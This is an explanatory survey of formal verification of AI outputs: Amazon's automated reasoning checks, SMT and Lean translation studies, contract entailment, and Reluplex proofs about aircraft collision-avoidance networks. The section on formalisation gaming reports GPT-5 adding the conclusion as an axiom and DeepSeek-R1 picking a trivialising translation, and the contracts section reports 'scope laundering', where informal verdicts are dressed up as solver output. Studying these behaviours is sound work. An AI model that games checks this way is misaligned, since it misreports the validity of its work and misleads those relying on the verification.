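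### What "over 99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues use "soundness" for a measured rate, not in the strict logical sense. They define it as 1 minus the share of all checked answers that were wrongly approved. Only a Valid verdict counts as an approval.

Their main test uses ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about long documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that ARc should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or turning a yes into a no. The 186 include 14 answers to questions that the documents do not answer. They ran all 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had corrected.

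| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness as defined by An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% |

With the default setting, ARc approved 10 wrong answers (10/1,689, or 0.6%) and left 962 of the 1,131 correct answers (85%) unconfirmed. Those 10 were about one in 18 of its 179 Valid verdicts, so an approved answer had a 94.4% chance of being correct in this test. A company would be mistaken to read "99.4% soundness" as that chance.

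A checker can score higher on soundness by approving fewer answers, and one that never approves anything scores 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also report the share of answers confirmed. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If a chatbot makes a mistake in one answer out of a hundred, approving everything gives a soundness of 99%. An and colleagues say that their customers, who handle thousands of conversations a day, mostly want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. That is useful to know, but a benchmark in which a third of the answers are wrong cannot show it for one company's chatbot.

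Comparing how often ARc approves correct and wrong answers gives a result that applies more easily to other settings. ARc approved 14.9% of the correct answers and 1.8% of the wrong ones, so a Valid verdict multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about eight. For the three language models that read the document and judged the answer, the factor was about six. The difference is modest and based on very few wrong approvals. ARc's ten could come from as few as four items, because each item was run three times.

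Most of ARc's advantage in the test seems to come from comparing translations. With only one translation, it approved about 12 correct answers for every wrong one, the same ratio as the three judges. With three translations, the ratio was 17 to 1. Requiring the three to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. If the errors had been independent, practically none would have remained, so the translations must often have been wrong about the same answers, or the policy model was wrong.

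These figures don't measure one advantage of the solver, which is that someone who knows the policy can check the grounds for its verdict. ARc returns the rules behind the verdict, or a concrete case in which the answer fails, while a language model that rejects an answer can only offer an explanation that may itself be wrong.

Human correction of the policy model probably matters more than any of this. For Ryanair's policy, An and colleagues compared the automatic version with one that people had spent several hours correcting. On 62 test items, the automatic version approved 2 of 18 wrong answers, a soundness of 96.8%, below their target. The corrected version approved none, and the share of correct answers it confirmed rose from 25% to 45.5%. However, two thirds of the test items may have influenced the corrections, and 18 wrong answers is a small sample. A checker that approves 15% of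 wrong answers would still approve none of the 18 about one time in twenty.

The people correcting the policy also had to decide what it meant. Under the policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight, and no solver can resolve that ambiguity. An and colleagues list numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions among the other things that are hard to formalise without human help.

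ARc's logical guarantee covers only the solver's step. If the rules and the translation of the answer are right, and the solver has no bug, a Valid conclusion follows from the policy. Everything before that step has a measured error rate, which could differ for other documents and for the mistakes real chatbots make. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding*, a reference page for programmers, nevertheless defines a Valid finding as one whose claims are "definitively true", with "no possible alternative interpretations".

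### Revising answers until they pass

A language model can use ARc's feedback to revise an unconfirmed answer, or a human agent can take over. Without such a fallback, leaving 85% of correct answers unconfirmed would make many services useless. An and colleagues tried automatic revision with corrected policies from six businesses, and the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. On ConditionalQA, where nobody had corrected the policies, it rose from 10.5% to only 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten.

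Revision helps most when an answer merely lacks a condition. It also makes it easier for a wrong answer to be approved, because the chatbot keeps changing its text until the checker accepts it. The soundness figures in the table come from a single check of each answer, so they do not directly apply to revised answers. Some evidence suggests that ARc holds up better under repeated revision than the alternatives. After up to ten rounds, it had approved an answer to 1 of the 14 questions that the documents do not answer, while the three judges had approved answers to 9 and three other methods had approved answers to all 14.

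### Where translation into logic helps and where it hurts

Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* that translating a problem into logic can make a language model's answers much more or much less accurate. They tested five models on four sets of reasoning problems. The models either answered directly or wrote an SMT-LIB program, which Z3 then solved. In the results summary, the changes in accuracy range from a gain of 34.8 percentage points to a loss of 44.5.

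| Model and problem set | Direct answer | Through Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, ProofWriter | 40.6% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, ProofWriter | 94.2% | 49.4% |
| o3-mini, FOLIO | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek v3, ProntoQA | 100.0% | 45.0% |

The last row shows a bigger loss of accuracy than the one in the summary. ProofWriter problems state all their facts and rules explicitly, so they are comparatively easy to translate, and a weak reasoner benefits from leaving the deduction to Z3. But DeepSeek R1 was already good at these problems, and it lost almost half its accuracy when it did the same. Z3's deductions are reliable in both cases, so the result depends on whether the model makes more mistakes in translating than it would have made in reasoning.

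These models are now old, and today's would probably translate better. The test also differs from Amazon's checks, because each model had to formalise a whole problem in one go, with no human corrections and no requirement that several translations agree. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that adding a solver makes a system more accurate.

Ganguly and colleagues also looked for signs that a translation was wrong. The model's confidence in each word it wrote was a poor guide. They got a better signal by having the same model translate the same problem several times and measuring how much the structure of the SMT-LIB programs varied. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, this measure ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one about 93% of the time. On StrategyQA, whose questions require general knowledge, the figure was 74%. The measure can miss factual errors because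 a model that is wrong about a fact can write the same wrong program every time.

### From the verdict to the sentence a user reads

In many systems, a language model reads the solver's verdict and writes the reply the user sees, and the solver's certificate does not cover that reply. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested only this last step. They generated small propositional formulas, used Z3 to decide whether each was satisfiable, confirmed the result independently, and asked five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters to report it.

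Under neutral conditions, four of the models always reported the verdict correctly, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. When the input also contained text meant to mislead, all five models reversed verdicts much more often, sometimes after correctly repeating the solver's result in the same reply. Huang and Deng did not test any of the large commercial models, which may do better.

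The proposed remedy is to have an ordinary program state the conclusion instead of the language model. If Z3's verdict determines the answer, the program can print "This formula has no solution" whenever Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", and the language model can at most add an explanation.

ARc partly avoids the problem because it works in the opposite order. The chatbot writes its answer first, and ARc checks that text. If the company shows the customer the same text, nobody has to describe the verdict. But according to AWS, ARc returns findings and never blocks an answer, so the company's own software has to decide what to do with the findings. If a language model rewrites the answer, the new text needs a new check.

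The verdict Satisfiable is particularly easy to misreport. For the customer who bought an item 12 days ago and did not mention a receipt, it means the policy allows either outcome. A chatbot could truthfully describe the promised refund as "consistent with our policy", but the customer would probably then go to the shop without the receipt.

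## Contracts and step-by-step arguments translated into logic

A company that uses Amazon's checks wrote its own refund policy, so someone there can say what an unclear rule means. People interpreting a signed contract often have only the text, and the two sides may want it to mean different things. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with an SMT solver as judges of what such a text implies.

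Wang and colleagues took their material from ContractNLI, a public dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage with a claim, which the passage may entail, contradict or neither (labelled "neutral"). The original labels reflect how people ordinarily read contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled several hundred items by a stricter rule, under which a passage entails a claim only if the passage cannot be true while the claim is false. They changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. They also rewrote some claims to remove the need for an unstated assumption, which brought the total to 610 items.

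### A clause with a missing assumption

One agreement allows the recipient to use confidential information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This clause does not strictly entail the claim that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, although many readers would say it does. Suppose two companies exchanged information to plan a merger that their agreement never mentions. A recipient who uses the information to plan the merger obeys the clause but violates the claim. An SMT solver searches for this kind of counterexample, and because one exists, the strict label is neutral. If we add the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, no counterexample remains and the clause entails the claim.

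Five models judged the items in three ways. First, each model read the passage and gave a verdict. Second, it translated the passage and the claim into first-order logic and reported a verdict as if it had run a solver. Third, the solver Z3 ran on the model's translation. The last column of the table gives the share of items for which the model produced no usable program, even after three rounds of corrections.

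| Model | Own verdict | Verdict in formal style | Translation and Z3 | No usable program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 48%. The formal style scored higher than the Z3 solver for all five models and was the best method for three of them. According to Wang and colleagues, Z3 accepts only what follows from the stated text, while the models score higher because they fill in missing information without saying so.

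The errors support the first half of this explanation. When the models gave their own verdicts, they mistook neutral items for entailments, and these errors made up 12% to 30% of all items. With Z3, the range was 1% to 13%.

The second half is harder to accept, because Wang and colleagues scored the answers against the strict labels. A model that supplies an unstated assumption should lose points by that standard. Much of the solver's deficit seems to come from programs that did not work. Among the items with a usable program, DeepSeek's accuracy with Z3 rises from 45.3% to about 59%, and GPT's from 60.3% to about 64%, close to their scores in the formal style. The unusable programs may have belonged to harder items, in which case this comparison somewhat overstates how well the solver does. For Qwen, a gap of about 12 points remains. Claude's figures are inconsistent. Its errors with Z3,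 listed by type, add up to 12.0% of the items, but its accuracy implies an error rate of 25.5%. If the lower error rate were right, Claude would have done better with Z3 than in the formal style.

### Is the solver too strict?

Some of the strict labels look too strict. One passage covers all disclosed information, regardless of the way or form in which someone discloses or records it. The claim tested against it is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. Wang and colleagues label this claim neutral because nothing in the passage equates speech with a "way or form" of disclosure. But speech plainly is a way of disclosing information, and no contract could list every such fact about what words mean. Lawyers also rely on background rules, for example that a contractual duty does not require anyone to break the law. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of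 the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether an item was an entailment or neutral.

The merger example supports the opposite view, that the models are sometimes right without justification. Another clause in the agreement may well state the purpose of the disclosure, but a model that just answers "entailment" gives the reader no reason to look for it. If there is no such clause, the answer is wrong.

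Both views are partly right because they concern different assumptions. Speech is a way of disclosing information under any contract, but a reader has to check each contract to see whether it states the purpose. A solver treats both assumptions as missing, and a model may supply both without comment. Wang and colleagues propose that a solver should find the smallest set of extra statements that would turn "neutral" into "entailment" and show it to a lawyer. In the merger example, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose. They have not tested this, but it seems better than using a solver to give a final verdict.

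Translating text into logic does not by itself keep out unstated assumptions. The prompt told the models to write background assumptions as formulas, and they sometimes invented them. For a clause about returning materials on request, one translation added permissions and rules about which duties survive the agreement, none of which are in the clause. Z3's deductions are then valid for the formulas but not necessarily for the actual contract. The invented rules are visible in the formulas, where a reader can find and reject them. The abstract of *Know Your Limits* listed by the machine-learning conference ICML identifies the main problem as the lack of a clear boundary between valid inference and unjustified assumption, rather than hallucination.

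### Safe: one Lean theorem for each step

A step-by-step argument should be easier to check than a bare verdict, because each step contains a smaller claim. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mathematical solutions written by language models. For each step, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem stating that the step's conclusion follows from its premises. Another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem, and Lean checks each attempt.

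In one problem, *n* leaves remainder 2 on division by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6). One step of the solution rewrites this expression as (4)(6)(1). Taken literally, this is false, since for *n* = 2 the product is 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, not 24. The Lean theorem states only that the two products leave the same remainder on division by 7, which is true, and the prover proves it. The translation added "modulo 7" from the context. This is also an unstated assumption, but it is harmless because the whole problem is about remainders.

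Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check (for example, because it only repeats something), GPT-4o fails to formalise it, the prover proves it, or the prover fails to prove it. Liu and colleagues collected 30,809 theorems from Llama 3.1's solutions, and the prover proved 81.2% of them. A failure is hard to interpret because the step or its translation may be wrong, or the prover may have missed a proof.

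Safe therefore uses a very small neural network to turn the sequence of states into a score, rather than rejecting a solution for one unproved step. It combines this score with that of a reward model, a language model trained to predict whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer. It picks the highest-scoring of five solutions. The table shows how often the selected answer was right on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

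| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 49.1% | 76.9% | 40.8% |
| Selection by the Lean states alone | 55.1% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Selection by the best reward model alone | 58.1% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| Safe | 60.0% | 80.4% | 52.4% |
| At least one of the five is right | 70.8% | 87.8% | 62.6% |

The Lean states are clearly informative, given that the small network never sees the text of the solution. But they improve on the reward model alone by only 0.6 to 2.7 points, and checking a step takes about four to eight times as many model calls. Safe also selects the most promising solution without certifying it, and the individual Lean proofs certify only the theorems that GPT-4o wrote.

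### MATP: which steps follow from the premises

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a system called MATP that gives a verdict on each step of a model's argument. It handles logic problems with stated premises and a proposed conclusion. GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and all the steps into first-order logic together, so that the same word is more likely to get the same symbol throughout. The theorem prover Vampire then tries to derive each step, or its negation, from the premises. If it can derive neither, MATP marks the step "unknown". Finally, Vampire tests whether the true steps together are enough to settle the conclusion.

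The last test catches arguments that reach the right answer by accident. In one case, GPT-3.5 was asked to decide whether Fiona is not big. It proved that Anne is big, then gave the correct answer about Fiona.

Zheng and colleagues ran MATP on 10,830 arguments by ten language models and labelled the steps in a sample by hand. MATP's verdicts on the steps scored between 84 and 94 out of 100 on the three problem sets. GPT-4o scored between 45 and 49 when it judged the steps directly. MATP's advantage over a language model as judge is much larger than that of Amazon's checks, probably because these problems state all or most of the facts they need.

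In these tests, however, MATP had an answer key, which it would lack in practice. If Vampire's verdict on the conclusion contradicts the key, MATP discards the translation and tries again, up to three times. It still failed on 31.9% of the arguments in FOLIO, a set of problems in fairly natural English. The published rates imply that in about 28% of all cases the final translation ran without error but led to a verdict that did not match the key, though some of FOLIO's answers are themselves wrong. Without the key, MATP would have accepted those translations and used them to judge the steps.

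Even a translation that passes this test can misrepresent a step. DeepSeek-R1 wrote, "A pet dog is a type of pet", which is trivially true. GPT-4o translated it as "every dog is a pet", which the premises do not imply, so MATP marked the step as unknown.

### Translators that hide mistakes

The pet-dog error means someone has to recheck a good argument. The opposite error is worse, because if a translator turns a false step into a true statement, the prover will prove that statement and so certify a different argument from the one that was given.

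In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for both errors. They took 12,784 steps from 1,179 correct mathematical solutions and had GPT-5.2 introduce a subtle mistake into each. Eight AI translators put the original and altered steps into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute every resulting statement. Three language models checked the alterations and, on average, judged that 97.8% had made the step false. If an altered step yields a provable statement, the translation is almost certainly unfaithful. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction, although the translators did more than correct mistakes, as these examples from the study show.

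| Altered step | What the translator did | Why Lean accepts the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun restored the correct value, 108 | the statement is true |
| A line segment has length 12 (really 13) | GPT-5.2 wrote 12 = 12 | the statement is empty |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 also made the equation a premise | the premise is the conclusion |
| 1/(*n*² + 5*n* + 4) = 1/((*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)) | Qwen Plus made *n* a natural number | Lean rounds both fractions down to 0 |
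| If 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (really 45) | Kimina made *x* a natural number | no natural number satisfies the premise, so anything follows |

Only StepFun corrected the mistake itself. In the last three rows, the translator kept the false equation as the conclusion and changed something around it, so a reader who compares only the conclusions would miss the change.

Four of the eight translators are small models trained to write Lean, and all four silently corrected many errors. Goedel was the best of them at turning correct steps into statements that hold, but it also silently corrected the most errors on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect the cause is the training, which aims at correct Lean proofs and so favours provable statements. The four general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, silently corrected errors less often.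 However, their prompt included an instruction not to correct errors and an example translation that kept a wrong sum, which may explain part of their advantage.

Cornish and colleagues also repeated the test on the specialised translators, using simple text rules to introduce the mistakes, such as changing the last number in a step. The share of Goedel's statements that were provable rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. They think cruder mistakes are easier to detect and correct. But the rules sometimes leave a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", so silent correction may not explain the whole increase.

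The test needs no reference translations, and with a weak prover it can miss failures but won't report false ones. But it cannot show that a translation is faithful. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one would get a perfect score. Safe's translator, GPT-4o, was not among the eight translators tested, so the results do not show how many of the theorems in Safe's collection are silent corrections.

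### One model in charge of translation and proof

In FaithformBench, one model wrote the statements and another proved them. A model that does both jobs could make its own proof easier by changing the translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. It counts a translation error as gaming if the error allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whether or not the model intended it.

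The models attempted 303 logic problems three times under each condition. They wrote the premises as Lean axioms and tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. In one condition, they could choose the answer, including "uncertain". In another, they had to prove a given answer or report failure, and they got each problem twice, once with each answer. A third condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the example of an honest failure. If a model proves both answers to the same problem, either the premises contradict each other or at least one translation is unfaithful.

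When Kim and colleagues told the models which answer to prove, the models reported that they could not in 40% to 76% of cases, depending on the condition. Claude Opus 4.5 examined 124 proofs of wrong answers and judged that 95 used a faithful translation. Telling the models which answer to prove seems to have had some effect, since 17 of 49 translations were unfaithful when they were told and 12 of 75 when they were not.

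Kim and colleagues then split the task into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing them. This should have made gaming harder, but GPT-5 added new axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 additions they analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after failed attempts at a proof.

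A program can easily catch an added axiom by comparing the two lists of axioms and rejecting any proof that uses a new one. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof did something similar when they compared its final theorem with a separate file. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors were already in the axioms it wrote first, so comparing the stages did not reveal them.

One problem shows both patterns. Its premises describe a win at a certain place, but its conclusion is about a win at an event. The proof needs a further rule that whoever won at the place where an event was held won at the event. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then reported "uncertain" because it recognised that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as a win at the event "would make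 the theorem trivial", but it chose that reading anyway, and Lean accepted the proof. The missing rule is the same kind of gap as the unstated purpose in the merger example, and DeepSeek-R1 filled it in the translation, which proof checkers do not verify.

In another case, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge model missed the error. The low rates therefore include only detected unfaithfulness, and the true rates could be considerably higher, particularly among correct answers, of which Kim and colleagues checked only a sample.

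### Back into English

Amrollahi and colleagues tested a partial remedy, round-trip translation, on Texas law. Their system translated a formal rule back into English, translated that English into logic again, and used Z3 to compare the two formal versions. When they differed, the system redid the first translation that seemed to have changed the meaning and every step after it.

A separate, much smaller language model measured drift in meaning by comparing each original rule with the English version made from the logic. Rules that still failed Z3's check after repairs showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as rules that passed. The repair process never used this measure, so the result is reasonably independent evidence that rules that pass the check are translated more faithfully.

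The weak point of targeted repair was finding the faulty translation. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, targeted repair worked better than redoing the whole sequence. GPT-5.2 often picked the wrong translation and the advantage disappeared, but the advantage returned when Claude took over only the job of finding the fault.

Like a dropped condition, a silent correction or an invented contract clause can pass the check because it carries over from the first translation to the later ones. A failed check is also inconclusive, since the mistake may have come after a correct first translation.

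For contracts, the intermediate English version may be more useful than Z3's result. A lawyer who cannot read formulas can compare it with the original and see whether the model has added a claim such as "The agreement states the purpose of the disclosure". This only works if the English version includes every detail. In the example with 3^*x* = 5, it would have to include the condition that *x* is a natural number.

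The equivalence check is also much easier for Texas traffic rules than for mathematics. Amrollahi and colleagues gave the models a fixed vocabulary for each area of law, and Z3 decided every comparison in under a second. No general procedure can decide whether two Lean statements are equivalent, and the methods Min and colleagues tested identified fewer than half of the true matches.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

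Even a faithful translation and a valid proof certify only the argument as written. The model may have reached its answer in some other way.

The models Wang and colleagues tested reported formal-style verdicts as if a solver had produced them, but Z3 often gave a different result when run on the same formulas. GPT reported an entailment or a contradiction where Z3 found neither in 15.3% of cases. For Qwen the figure was 52.5%, or 28.6% without the unusable programs. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because an informal judgement looks like the output of a logical procedure. In at most 4.4% of cases, Z3 correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model had missed.

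The final answer can also contradict the model's own reasoning. In the problem about Max's design, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning led to "uncertain", but its final answer was "true". The correct answer was "false". Zheng and colleagues found a case in which GPT-4o correctly derived that Bob is white and then gave the wrong answer about him.

Such mismatches show that the written steps did not determine the answer. A match is weaker evidence that they did, because a model could settle on an answer first and then write a valid argument for it. MATP would rate that argument as highly as one that had led to the answer. Telling the two apart would require changing a step partway through to see whether the answer changes, or studying the computation inside the network.

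It hardly matters whether a model reached a mathematical solution through the argument it gives, just as it does not matter how someone found the factors of 8051. It matters more when a law firm checks a model's arguments about ten contracts and then relies on its verdicts for the next thousand. Ten valid arguments are good evidence about those ten contracts, but if the model reached its verdicts in some other way, they are little evidence of how it will judge the rest.

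## Aircraft collision avoidance: a neural network written as linear arithmetic

A collision avoidance system has to act within seconds, often in a situation nobody has tested, so a person can't review a doubtful output the way a law firm can reread a doubtful contract. The system needs a worst-case guarantee, proved in advance for every input in a stated region.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It measures the position and movement of another aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft keep its course, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The developers originally stored the advisories in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together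 need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The network has six layers between input and output, with 300 units in total.

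Engineers had tested collision avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that such tests are not enough for a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and a wrong advisory could lie between any two tested points. They built a verifier, also called Reluplex, to search a whole region of inputs at once.

### Two linear cases for each unit

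A unit in these networks computes a weighted sum *z* of values from the previous layer and outputs the larger of 0 and *z*, a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The weighted sum is already linear arithmetic. ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases. Either *z* ≥ 0 and the output is *z*, or *z* ≤ 0 and the output is 0.

If we fix a case for every unit, the network becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. As with an SMT solver, we add the region of inputs and the negation of the property to the list. A standard algorithm then determines whether the list has a solution, which would be an input that violates the property. The question is decidable because the number of combinations of cases is finite, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

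Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means a violation is quick to check once found, but a fast algorithm for finding one in every case would also solve SAT and thousands of other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The proof turns propositional formulas into networks. If *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, the clause "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), which is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. "Not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. A network can then add up the clauses' values. For the four contradictory clauses in the first section, the sum is 3 for every assignment, so proving that it never reaches 4 amounts to refuting the formula. But real inputs can lie between 0 and 1, and at *x* = *y* = 1/2 the sum is 4. Katz and colleagues therefore add units that force each input to be very close to 0 or 1.

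### Bounds and splits

A network with two units can show how verifiers avoid most of the cases. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 2, its output is *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), and we want to prove that *y* is never more than 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation computes a range for each value separately. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The largest difference these ranges allow is 2 − 0, so *y* ≤ 2. This bound is true but too weak, because the method ignores the fact that both units depend on the same *x*. The first unit reaches 2 only at *x* = 2, and the second is 0 only when *x* ≤ 1, so the two cannot happen together.

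An exact method considers the cases separately. The first unit is always in its upper case, because *x* is never negative. The second switches at *x* = 1, so we split there:

- If *x* ≤ 1, then *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* ≥ 1, then *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

Together, the two cases prove *y* ≤ 1.

A better form of bound propagation uses straight lines as bounds instead of numbers. ReLU(*z*) is never less than *z*, so ReLU(*x* − 1) ≥ *x* − 1, and therefore *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. This proves the claim without a split. The bound ReLU(*x* − 1) ≥ 0 is also true but gives only *y* ≤ *x* ≤ 2, so the result depends on choosing a good line.

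In a large network, no choice of lines fits every unit well, and the errors grow from layer to layer. Branch and bound combines linear bounds with case splitting. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too weak, it splits the region or one unit into two cases and computes new bounds for each. It drops every part where the bounds prove the claim, and it stops when no parts remain or it finds a violation.

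Bound propagation by itself is fast but incomplete. Adding splitting makes it complete in principle, but *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. The paper's verifier, MIPVerify, uses a variable that must be 0 or 1 to represent which case each unit is in, then passes the problem to a general optimisation solver. MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that alters the network's answer, and it could handle a network of more than 100,000 units.

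### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, so that it can postpone splitting. It uses separate variables for a unit's value before and after ReLU, and it temporarily allows the second to differ from the ReLU of the first.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and we ask whether the output can be at least 0.5 for some *x* between 0 and 1. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5 by raising the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's value before ReLU is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well. This makes *x* equal to 0.5 and the second unit's value before ReLU equal to −0.5, which fits that unit's output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting.

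Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it runs, so splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues compared it with general solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks. In four hours, Z3 solved none of them and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

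They then tested ten properties of the aircraft networks. The times in the table cover only the runs that gave an answer.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23.0 |
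| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
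| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 5.5 |

The two failures had different consequences. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. There had already been signs of this discrepancy in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, people examined the violations and judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they can give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong, and the failed proof helped people notice.

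### Property 3 and safe flight

Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the aircraft. Its formal version uses the distance *ρ* in feet, the direction *θ* in which the intruder lies and its heading *ψ*, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the two speeds in feet per second:

1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800
−0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06
*ψ* ≥ 3.10
*v*_own ≥ 980
*v*_int ≥ 960

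For every input that satisfies these inequalities, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. To prove this, the verifier adds four inequalities that require this score to be the lowest and shows that the combined system has no solution.

The property does not require the correct turn, so a network that turned the aircraft towards the intruder, or recommended a weak turn where a strong one was necessary, would still satisfy it. It also covers only half of the near-head-on headings. Angles run from −*π* to *π*, so a slight deviation from head-on gives a *ψ* just below 3.14 on one side and just above −3.14 on the other, and the property excludes the second case.

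The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways, even if it begins at once. If the two were at the same altitude and heading straight for each other, the advisory would come too late. Property 3 is better understood as a test for a gross error in the network, and failing it would be alarming.

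A proof about one advisory also does not cover what happens over time. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course and determines which network runs next. Sensors are inaccurate, the aircraft responds with a delay, and the intruder may turn as well. Katz and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the networks prevent collisions. They suggest combining their method with a separate analysis that had examined an ACAS X table and identified input regions from which no collision can occur.

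### Where decidability ends

The method works because ReLU is made of two straight lines. Many networks instead use smooth curves, such as the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which contains an exponential. Tarski's decision procedure covers addition and multiplication of real numbers. He asked whether a decision procedure still exists when we add the exponential function, and nobody knows. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that one does exist if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

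Engineers can still verify such networks in practice. Bound propagation needs only a straight line above the curve and another below it, and many claims have enough slack for these bounds to prove them. But no method is known to settle every claim.

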